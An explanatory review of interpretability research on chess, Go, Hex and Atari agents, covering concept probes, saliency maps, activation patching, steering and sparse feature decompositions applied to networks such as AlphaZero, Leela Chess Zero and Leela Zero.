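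As an independent check, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied 100 games from each of three matches between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, which the version at 32,000 steps exploited. The version at 64,000 steps was better at king safety in unbalanced positions. The version at 128,000 steps was better at judging which attacks would work, so it could accept a sacrifice, defend well and win with the extra material.

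Kramnik's impressions fit the regression well, and together they make it likely that AlphaZero's valuations came to reflect real features of chess. But the regression weights reflect correlations. If winning positions usually have mobile pieces, mobility will help predict the value head's output even if the network never calculates mobility.

### Four training runs and two replies

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero networks trained from different random starting points. In the Ruy Lopez, a centuries-old opening, White's third move brings out a bishop to attack the knight that defends Black's central pawn. Black usually replies by attacking the bishop with the pawn move a6, or by playing the Berlin Defence, Nf6, which brings out the other knight. After a million training steps, the policy heads gave these moves the following probabilities:

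| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nf6 (Berlin Defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Human players long thought the Berlin slightly worse for Black, until Kramnik championed it at the highest level. Opening theorists see no major difference between the Berlin and a6, so the strong preferences are mostly accidents of training, just as a Go agent can drop one of several near-equal corner sequences. Anyone who had only the second run might have concluded that AlphaZero had found a serious flaw in a6, while the first run would have suggested the opposite. Such accidents show up only when several runs are compared. The figures come from the policy head, though, so they don't show that the value heads disagreed.

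### Testing whether an agent uses a concept

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, by Lovering, Forde and colleagues, combined probes with tests of play to study an AlphaZero agent for Hex on a 9×9 board. One of the concepts they studied was the *bridge*, a pair of stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other, so the stones are effectively connected. Another was the *dead cell*, an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it.

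They generated 2,500 boards for each concept. In boards without the concept, the stones that would have formed the pattern were placed at random. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same fixed way, which preserved the information but destroyed its meaning in Hex. The difference in accuracy between real and rearranged boards shows how much the probe's accuracy depends on the structure of the game. Probes easily detected two ladder patterns, but the control probes also did well on them, perhaps because ladders occur along the edges and can take only a few forms.

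For each test of play, Lovering and colleagues built 100 positions in which the agent had to use the concept correctly or lose. By the end of training, the agent could use bridges and the other connecting patterns to win. It did worse with dead cells and still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. Probes could detect dead cells in the network, though less well than most other concepts. The wasted moves may have the same harmless cause as the agent's habit of prolonging won games.

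The agent started passing the tests before the probes started to improve. Search apparently found the right moves first, and the network learned the patterns later, as training made the policy head imitate the search. A probe of the network can therefore miss something the whole agent already does.

Passing a test does not prove understanding either. Lovering and colleagues point out that an agent could pass all their tests of connecting patterns simply by interrupting the opponent's nearly complete chain. They also did not check whether the agent misplayed the particular boards on which the probe failed, so they have shown only a correlation between the encoded concept and the move.

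### King safety in Stockfish's network

Stockfish replaced its hand-written formula with a small neural network as its main evaluation in 2020, as Sandmann and colleagues explain. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compared the two on 100,000 positions using version 14.1, which still included both. They tried to predict the network's evaluation from the 13 concepts in the old formula, such as material, mobility and passed pawns. The best weighted sum of these concepts explained less than half of the variation in the network's output.

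They measured each concept's importance by its *Shapley value*, the average amount it adds to r² across all combinations of the other concepts. Material had the highest value for both evaluations, 0.573 for the formula and 0.412 for the network. King safety had a value of 0.086 for the formula and 0.019 for the network. The network's Shapley values add up to about 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with a model that explains less than half of the variation, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

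Pálsson and Björnsson concluded that the network does take king safety into account, despite the low figure for it. They examined positions where the network and the formula disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a queen or rook could immediately attack the king, while the network's evaluation was more realistic. The network's evaluation also reflected forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, which the formula could assess only with the help of search.

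They inspected these positions by hand and did not count how often each evaluation was right. Still, introducing the network immediately raised Stockfish's rating by 80 points, so the network's departures from the formula were probably improvements on the whole. When a probe for "king safety" fails, the network may have a better measure of king safety than the probe's definition.

### Removing pieces to explain a move

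Attribution starts from one position and one output. In a *saliency map*, each part of the input receives a score for how much it affects that output. For a chess position s, researchers can remove one piece to get a new position s′ and compute

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[V(s) - V(s')]^2$$

For video games, they blur a small area of the screen instead. Some maps measure the change in the move probabilities or in the action value of the chosen move.

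Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, showed why such scores can mislead. In one of their chess positions, White plays a bishop move that attacks a rook and a queen, and it works because a knight protects the bishop. Removing White's own queen lowers the value of every move, so the simpler maps highlight the queen, although it has nothing to do with the tactic. Their method, SARFA, asks how much a piece matters to the chosen move â compared with the alternatives:

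$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

D_KL measures how much the removal changes the values of the other moves relative to one another. If their relative values stay the same, D_KL is 0 and K is 1.

In a made-up position, the agent chooses the first of three moves worth 2, 1 and 1, so P is 0.58. If removing the queen lowers all three values by 3, P stays at 0.58 and the queen scores 0. If removing the knight lowers only the chosen move's value, from 2 to 0, P falls to 0.16 and the knight scores 0.59. If removing an enemy pawn leaves the chosen move at 2 but raises one alternative from 1 to 3, P falls to 0.24, K drops to 0.75 because the alternatives now differ, and the pawn scores 0.46. SARFA thus discounts the queen completely but the pawn only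 partly, although neither has anything to do with why the chosen move works.

In a Go example, an earlier type of map highlighted nearly every stone on the board. SARFA picked out four white stones that the agent was trying to capture and the black stones around them. Puri and colleagues also gave chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, with these results:

| Map shown with the puzzle | Solved | Average time |
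|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Change in the position's value and move probabilities | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Change in the chosen move's value | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

The paper's text describes the last kind of map as marginally better than none, which contradicts these figures. If the figures are right, a poor map is worse than no map. SARFA's success shows that its maps contain useful hints, but the hints came from a program that had already found the right move. A map could help people solve a puzzle without accurately describing how the program chose its move.

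*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) distinguishes a saliency map's agreement with human reasoning from its fidelity to the agent's own. It recommends checking whether the map depends on what the network has learned, much as researchers compare a probe's results with those from an untrained network. At the time, there was very little work of this kind on game-playing agents.

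### When the explanation fails a test

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) made a more general objection in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation, but the researchers who made them had tested only three with additional experiments.

In Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, agents often open a tunnel through the wall. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation was that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should move the highlighting with it. Atrey and colleagues shifted and mirrored the bricks, and the highlighting did not follow the tunnel consistently, even when they also moved the ball and paddle.

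In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the score display. Atrey and colleagues fixed the displayed score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, but the maps looked much the same each time. The strength of the highlighting therefore indicated little about how the score affected play. They also tested the impression that enemies became more prominent in the maps as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, prominence did not correlate substantially with distance, and moving the enemies closer barely changed it.

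The Breakout map may have been accurate and only the explanation wrong. Networks often treat mirror images differently, so the agent may have responded to a tunnel in one place and not in another. SARFA makes maps more specific to the chosen move but doesn't test people's explanations of them. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to suggest explanations, then testing each one by stating a prediction and changing the game. For a chess agent, that could mean moving an exposed king to safety while keeping the rest of the position as similar as possible.

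### Tracing a value function's errors in CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, went further by testing their explanations on the network itself. They trained an agent on CoinRun, the coin-collecting video game. Its value function estimated the probability of completing the level, with a small discount for delay. They divided this value among the activations **a** of a middle layer:

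$$\int_{0}^{1} \nabla F(\alpha\mathbf{a})\,d\alpha \odot \mathbf{a}$$

F is the part of the network that turns these activations into a value. The formula raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and adds up how much each one changes the value along the way. The contributions sum exactly to the difference between the actual value and the baseline, which is the value with all activations at zero. If the value is 0.94 and the baseline is 0.90, a coin might contribute +0.07 and an obstacle −0.03.

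Hilton and colleagues then grouped the activations into a few features, which turned out to correspond to coins, circular saws, enemies and other objects. This let them explain sudden errors. In one frame, the value jumped from 95% to 98% because the network treated a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network confused the crouching agent with a saw. Each error lasted a single frame and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

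To test the saw feature, they edited the network so that later layers no longer received it. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent failed by hitting a saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. The feature therefore mattered specifically for avoiding saws. But when saws were invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels by hitting them, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws.

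Attribution can still be ambiguous. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every CoinRun level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both rules give the same value in training, and they give different values only when someone separates the coin from the wall, as Langosco and colleagues later did. A similar overlap between concepts could explain the negative weight for imbalance in AlphaZero's value head.

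The features also became much harder to interpret when training was less varied. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. It completed about 63% of new levels, compared with 99% for agents trained on 100,000. Two researchers rated the features of the 100-level agents 4% to 53% interpretable, and those of the 100,000-level agents 70% to 96%. Hilton and colleagues consider the link between variety and interpretability highly unproven, partly because the ratings were subjective. If the link holds in board games, the unusual positions where values are least reliable will also be the hardest to explain.

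### Newer networks and language models

Recent studies have found human concepts less stable than the early work on AlphaZero might suggest. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Unlike AlphaZero, it learned from Stockfish's evaluations. Probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to 50–65% by the fifteenth of 18 layers.

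Lomasov and colleagues also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess that randomises the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions. For well-placed knights that enemy pawns cannot drive away, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its later layers resemble human thinking less. The network also plays far worse in Chess960, which fits the claim about memorisation.

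The second claim is harder to accept. McGrath and colleagues had already seen some concepts fade in AlphaZero's later layers, and the network may have used the information by then. Lomasov and colleagues don't compare against an untrained network in their main results, so it is also unclear how much of the early layers' accuracy came from training. Part of the drop in Chess960 could come from the probes, which were trained to recognise the concepts in ordinary positions.

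Language models allow a different test because they can name a concept and evaluate a move in words. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) studied LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and explains them. They trained it further to label moves with Go terms and to predict win rates. They then built 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the placement of one stone. In the first position of each pair, one move put a group in atari and forced the opponent to respond, which Go players call *sente*. In the second, the group had an extra liberty, so the same move threatened nothing. KataGo estimated the average win rate after the move at 48.0% in the first position and 4.6% in the second.

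The model gave the right label in both positions for only 14.6% of the pairs. In 58.1%, it labelled the move atari both times. It seems to have detected groups that were short of liberties without reliably counting the liberties. Its accuracy on real ataris fell from 69.8% for groups of two stones to 58.0% for groups of five or more.

The model's predicted win rates were often close to 0% or 100%, so Chen, Deng and Paullada compared two moves only when one prediction was above 50% and the other below. In the second position of each pair, the model rated the worthless move above a good alternative in about four-fifths of these cases. It did so 90.8% of the time when it had wrongly labelled the worthless move as atari, and 50.0% of the time when it had labelled the move correctly. Its labels and win rates therefore tended to agree even when both were wrong.

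An explanation that matches an agent's valuation can therefore make a mistake more convincing. However, the comparisons covered only about a tenth of the positions, and the study cannot show whether the false label caused the preference or both came from the same misreading of the board. LoGos is also a much weaker player than KataGo, so its errors are not evidence against KataGo's values.

### Concepts that nobody thought to look for

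Decoding can show that a network calculates threats without search, or that a background shape caused a sudden rise in value. However, a network can represent king safety perfectly and still give it the wrong weight, so decoding cannot show that a valuation is correct. A greater problem for surprising valuations is that a probe finds only what its designer has defined. If an agent has learned something that no human has described, every probe for a human concept could succeed and still miss it.

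The old Stockfish concepts leave more than half of the variation in the new network's evaluation unexplained. Some of that variation must come from ordinary tactics, such as forks, which the old formula left to search. The rest could reflect new strategic insights, artefacts of training or familiar ideas combined in ways that a weighted sum cannot express.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) gives some support to the last possibility. It compares two ways of getting a language model to explain chess moves. One supplies the five most relevant of 21 concepts that probes had found in Leela, and the other searches for combinations of features that fit several example positions. On a measure of how well the explanations applied to new positions, the probe-based ones scored 0.051, the combinations 0.296 and a simple baseline 0.031. For a knight move from a 1980 game by the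 world champion Anatoly Karpov, the probe-based method identified a centralised knight, while the other combined material, king safety and attacking pressure. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since an explanation received zero if the model could not turn it into working code. The better explanation was also built from familiar human concepts, so the result shows that a short fixed list is inadequate but not that there are new ideas to find.

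McGrath and colleagues tried a method that needs no predefined list of concepts. They broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns and displayed them on the board. One pattern in the third layer counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. But people still had to recognise what each pattern meant, and most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. Later researchers have extracted concepts from AlphaZero that go beyond human ones and tried to teach them to grandmasters. For most surprising valuations, though, the layers that feed the value head are still the hardest to explain.

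## Changing the network's internals to see what drives its choices

A probe can find information about king safety in a network without showing that the network uses it to choose a move. Researchers can test whether it does with a causal intervention, in which they change the network's activations and measure how its output changes. If erasing the information doesn't change the output, the output probably doesn't depend on it, although the network may have a second copy elsewhere.

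Most of this research uses a single network from Leela Chess Zero. It has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and represents each of the 64 squares with 768 numbers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head calculates a weight that sets how much information one square receives from the other, so it has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. The policy head then scores each move from the final numbers on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands.

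### Four techniques on one position

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) use a position in which White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. They use this position to test whether the network's preference for the knight move depends on the rook move that follows.

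*Activation patching* copies activations from one position into another to see which ones affect the network's choice. The researchers run the network on the original position and record the probability of the knight move. They then make a small change on h6 that leads the network to reject the move, run it again and save the activations. Finally, they rerun the original position, but replace the activations for one square in one layer, such as h4 in layer 10, with the saved ones. If the knight move becomes much less likely, the replaced activations held information that the network needed to choose it.

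They measure the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. A drop of 1.88 lowers a probability of 50% to 13%, or one of 90% to 58%.

Researchers can also remove information instead of replacing it, which is called *ablation*. In this position, they could zero the one attention weight through which g6 receives information from h4 and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

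The *logit lens* shows what move the network would play if it stopped at an earlier layer. Researchers switch off every layer after layer 8, for example, and pass layer 8's output to the policy head. Repeating this for each layer shows when the knight move first becomes the top choice and whether it stays there. However, the policy head was trained on the last layer's output, so the moves it gives for earlier layers may be distorted.

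*Steering* adds the same set of numbers to the activations on every square to push the network towards or away from a concept. If king safety were keeping the network from sacrificing the knight, steering away from that concept should make the sacrifice more likely. Steering shows what can change the network's choice, but a large push may change it in a way that never occurs in normal play.

### Using a move before it happens

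Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning line. They discarded the puzzles that the main network got wrong and those that a weaker Leela network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough to solve the latter. About 22,500 remained. For patching, they chose changes to each position that greatly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's.

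The rook move in the example is the third move, counting both sides' moves. Patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 in layer 10. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55.

In later layers, the first move's landing square mattered most, so information seems to pass from the future move's square to the first move's. One attention head in layer 12 carries much of this information. Setting its single weight between the two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

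Some heads follow how a particular piece moves, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When a rook made the third move, the researchers cut the rook heads' connections out of the square it landed on, so these heads could not pass on what the rook would attack from there. They did the same for the other pieces. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while cutting the same connections in heads for the wrong piece had little effect. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

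These results are good evidence that the network uses a future move to choose the present one, at least in some positions. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary games, because the researchers selected puzzles that were likely to need it. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replied on the square the first move had gone to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares different lines.

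### How far ahead, and along how many lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's had a small effect, and a probe predicted the seventh move only slightly better than a probe trained on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

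The effect also depended on where the pieces landed. It was strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else, as in the knight sacrifice. It was weakest when the player's next move landed on the same square as the opponent's reply, as in a recapture. These cases ranked the same way for the third and fifth moves and roughly the same way for the seventh, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different depths.

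That mechanism doesn't explain every case. The layer 12 head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered more in lines ending in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in other lines. In some types of puzzle, no single head had a strong effect.

To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as one would expect if the two lines compete. But the effects were small, and some groups of puzzles contained only a few dozen positions.

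Cruz acknowledges that these experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned to mark every square from which a rook could soon give mate might produce much of the same evidence without working through the moves in order. Such a shortcut would be harmless in familiar positions but might fail in unusual ones. Puzzles taken from people's games are a weak test for such failures.

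### Correct moves that the last layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to puzzles the network gets wrong and found that its middle layers often favor the right move, but later layers drop it. They call these positions forgotten puzzles. A wrong answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network's look-ahead failed.

In one of them, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. Every other move leaves Black losing by the equivalent of more than four pawns. The logit lens gives these probabilities:

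| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes on h2 | 23.8% | 31.0% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen to c8 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The figure for layer 0 is little evidence of calculation, because that layer gives 98% of its probability to the queen's four possible captures, one of which happens to be the winning move. By layer 12, the other three captures have dropped to about 6%, which looks more like a judgement about this position. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the single attention weight that Jenner and colleagues had identified, the winning move's final probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead was therefore still contributing to the output, even though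 two quiet queen retreats had become more probable than the mate.

Sandmann and colleagues kept the 8,648 forgotten puzzles that met two conditions. A weaker network could not solve them, and the main network, after the right first move was played, gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate.

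Since early layers favour captures and checks, and most of the solutions are captures or checks, the middle layers could have been right by luck. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments to rule this out. Patching detected look-ahead in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test. They then took 2,068 of these in which the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the one attention weight moved the right move out of first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights. Cutting a similar connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%.

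These are lower bounds because the information can also take other routes. They show that many of the discarded solutions came partly from calculation, but not that all of them did.

### Pushing the network away from caution

To find out what overrides the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured which kinds of move each layer prefers. They took concepts such as king safety from Stockfish's old hand-written formula and calculated the average change that a layer's preferred moves would bring:

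$$\Delta c_{\ell} = \sum_{m} \pi_{\ell}(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)]$$

Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m, s_m is the position after the move, and c is the concept's value for the side that moves. If a layer gives 60% to a move that improves king safety by 10 centipawns and 40% to one that worsens it by 30, the result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 centipawns. In 10,000 positions from games between computers, the late layers put more weight on protecting the moving side's king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on attacking.

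They then steered the network against this caution. For each concept, they worked out the direction v in which to change the activations h so that the network's final preference for the concept would increase fastest, and added a multiple of it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\mathbf{v}$$

The direction has length 1, and n̄ is the average length of the activations in that layer. The best setting, with α = −0.5 in layer 13, reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the setting. Random directions had much smaller effects.

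On 10,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles, the same setting raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The network solved 519 additional puzzles and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than restore solutions the network had already found. Steering makes the network more aggressive, which helps on puzzles because the winning move is so often a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tested the steered network only on puzzles, not in full games.

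The recovery is strong evidence that a preference for safe moves suppresses sacrifices, but it doesn't show that the preference is bad overall. Measured with the logit lens, the network's rating rises from 1670 after layer 13 to 2268 after the last layer. The last layer brings the network's move probabilities closer to the visit shares of the training search 93% of the time on puzzles the network solves, but takes them further away 77.5% of the time on forgotten puzzles. The same late processing therefore helps in most positions and hurts in rare ones, as a shortcut does when training rewards average accuracy.

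The training objective did not ask for this mistake. Since an average of 93.1% of the training search's visits went to the right move, the policy head would have learned the solutions if the positions had occurred in training. Most probably never did. In normal play, search corrects the mistake, but at a cost. Sandmann and colleagues gave the full engine different numbers of simulations, first with the ordinary policy and then with the policy as it stood after layer 13. It chose the right first move in the following share of forgotten puzzles:

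| Policy | 1 simulation | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| After layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

### What the value head makes of the same positions

Sandmann and colleagues show in the 2026 revision of their paper that the value head had not found the solution that the policy head ignored. The value head did prefer the position after the right move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, but that comparison uses positions one move later.

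In the puzzle position, the value head gave the player an average winning chance of 21.6%, with 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the right move, the winning chance rose to 75.6%. In the mate in two, it rose from 1.4% to 99.8%. The value head therefore also rated a win as unlikely until the winning move was played.

Both outputs can be consistent with the same policy, since a position's value is the average of the values one move later, weighted by the policy's move probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues calculated this average from the network's outputs and got a winning chance of 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. The policy head gave the right move an average probability of 16.9%, and the value head gave the resulting positions a winning chance of about 75.7%. That move contributed 12.8 of the 23.0 percentage points.

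The agreement holds on average but not in every puzzle. In the mate-in-two puzzle, the policy head gave the winning move a probability of 5.8%, which implies a winning chance of about 6%, but the value head gave 1.4%.

The value head also underestimates the chance of winning relative to its training labels, which come from games played with search. Search would usually have found these solutions. A player who chose the right move 93.1% of the time and then won 75.6% of those games would have at least a 70% chance of winning. The value head's estimate of 21.6% fits a player who follows the policy head without search. One possible reason is that both heads take the same final layer as input, so neither can easily use a solution that the network has suppressed there.

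This affects how to interpret disagreements between the policy and value heads. If the policy head prefers one move but the value head assigns a higher value to the position after another, the value head has the advantage of evaluating a position in which that other move has already been played. Comparing values one move later is therefore often a good way to catch the policy head's mistakes. This fits Monroe and colleagues' finding that a Leela network achieved a higher rating when it chose its moves by value. However, the value head's estimate for the current position can share the policy head's blind spot.

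The 97.0% also comes from a favourable sample. The researchers kept only puzzles in which the network could find the correct continuation after the right first move, and the value head is likely to do better there than in positions the network plays badly throughout. Even so, the training search missed the solution in 49 of the 8,648 puzzles. In most of those, the value head rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search stopped exploring that move. Stockfish confirmed that the move won in all 49.

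Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks as well, but ran the interventions on only one. They don't explain exactly how the network implements its cautious play, and Stockfish's concepts only approximate what the network has learned. They measured steering by its effect on the moves chosen, so it remains untested whether the same intervention would correct the value head's pessimistic evaluations.

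### A mate in one that a pawn obscured

Researchers who steer with human concepts have to choose the concepts in advance. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, let the concepts come from the network. They studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, and trained a substitute for each of its processing steps. The substitute has to reproduce the original step's output **y** from its input **x** with only a few active components, called *features*:

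$$\mathbf{z} = \text{Top-}K(W_E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_D\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_D$$

The first formula calculates how active each of thousands of features is and sets all but the K largest values to zero. The second adds up the contributions of the remaining features, which gives a *sparse decomposition*. A network usually spreads each piece of information over many numbers, and allowing only a few features to be active encourages each one to stand for something specific. A similar method handles the attention heads.

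To check what a feature stands for, the researchers wrote a rule and compared it with the feature's activity. *Precision* is the share of the feature's activity that fits the rule, and *recall* is the share of the rule's cases in which the feature is active. A feature for the player's own pawns scored 100% on both. One for squares where the player's queen or rook could give check had 64.5% precision and 75.2% recall. Three chess players rated examples for consistency on a five-point scale, giving these features 4.15 and the network's individual neurons 2.05.

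In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture on g7. Lin and colleagues removed features one at a time to find out why. When they removed the feature marking White's pawn on g2, the figure for the mating move rose to 90.6%. Taking the pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%, although the pawn has nothing to do with the mate.

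Lin and colleagues suggest that the network overvalued the safety the pawn provided, which made it less responsive to an immediate win. Alternatively, the other moves may have looked worse because White's king is more exposed without the pawn. When they removed the feature, the policy head's raw score for the mate rose by about 1.5, but the scores for the two main alternatives fell by about 3.1 and 4.2.

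The later steps in their explanation also have modest effects. A feature connected with exchanging queens became 37% less active without the pawn feature, but when the researchers suppressed the queen-exchange feature directly, the mating move gained only 3.6 percentage points. When they moved a warning about a rook attack from g2 to g7, the rival pawn capture lost 3.2 points. The g2 pawn clearly influences the choice, but most of the route between them is still unknown.

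Other interventions in the same position revealed sound reasoning. The mate works partly because Black's rook on f7 doesn't protect h7. The network has a feature that marks squares an enemy rook defends along a rank, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied that activity to h7, as if the rook did defend it, the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. The network therefore represented the right tactical facts but still ranked the mate second. In a full game, this error would hardly matter, because Leela's search gives checkmate its exact score as soon as it tries the move.

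Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind the network's two favourite moves in many positions. The 100 most influential features for each move overlapped by an average of 7%, and by 1.6% when the network had a clear favourite. Different moves thus depend on largely separate calculations, which helps explain how the network can calculate one move correctly yet prefer another for a poor reason. However, the researchers studied only one network, and some of its features still have no clear meaning.

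### Reading ladders in Go

In Go, ladders test whether a network can do something close to step-by-step calculation. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examined how Leela Zero detects a *ladder breaker*, the distant stone that lets a fleeing group escape. Leela Zero suited this question better than KataGo because its input contains only recent board positions and whose turn it is, while KataGo's input includes information about ladders.

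Leela Zero's largest network has 40 blocks of layers, each with 256 channels. A channel is a grid holding one number for every point on the board. Using activation patching, Du traced the network's judgement of ladders to a very small part of the network, where one channel mattered far more than the others. That channel appears almost as early in the network as it could, given how many convolutional layers information about the distant stone must pass through to reach the ladder.

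Such a specialised channel suggests the network has learned something general about ladders rather than memorising particular positions. Du tested only a narrow set of ladder positions, though, so the channel might fail on unusual ones. An expert Go player who commented on the post pointed to known positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is in atari. The commenter thinks Leela Zero counts liberties with layers of rules of thumb, which would also help explain why Go programs misjudge some large encircling groups.

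The commenter also warned against testing only for literal liberties. A group with two liberties takes three moves to capture if the opponent needs a preparatory move before filling one of them, and strong players care about the number of moves. A network that appears to miscount liberties by the textbook definition may be tracking this more useful number.

### Inside the value head

All these experiments mainly explain how a network chooses moves. One reason is that the score Leela's policy head gives a move depends on two squares, so researchers have an obvious place to look. The value head compresses the information on each square to 32 numbers, combines all 2,048 numbers into 128, and uses those to calculate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Its result can therefore depend on interactions between any of the squares.

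Lin and colleagues found two features in BT4's last layer that follow its valuations. One is active across the whole board when the predicted value is above 0.8, with a precision of 89.9% and a recall of 41.6%. The other is active when the value is below −0.8, with a precision of 83.1% and a recall of 77.7%. The first misses more than half of the very favourable cases, so other features must also represent them. Since both rules refer to the network's own output, the scores measure only how well the features match its predictions, not whether those predictions are right or what led to them.

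Du read the weights of Leela Zero's value head directly and found that information about the board's value is stored in checkerboard patterns, which no human player would use to describe an advantage. The patterns show where the value head gets its information, but not which features of the game produced it.

The commenter on Du's post describes an earlier Go network that was trained only to predict human moves, not the winner or score, but developed channels that looked very much like a map of each side's likely territory. Value heads may therefore be able to build on knowledge that also helps with choosing moves. Sharing knowledge this way would make valuations more trustworthy where the knowledge is sound, but it would also spread errors to both heads, as seems to have happened in the forgotten puzzles.

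Users can also test Leela Zero by changing its input. Two input channels indicate which player receives the 7.5 points that compensate White for moving second. Users can set these channels to intermediate values, which never occurred in training, to see how the network would rate the position with less compensation. The commenter recalls that many smaller networks produced fairly reasonable evaluations, while some later and larger ones produced nonsensical ones. If that recollection is right, a stronger network hasn't necessarily learned a more general concept of what a point is worth.

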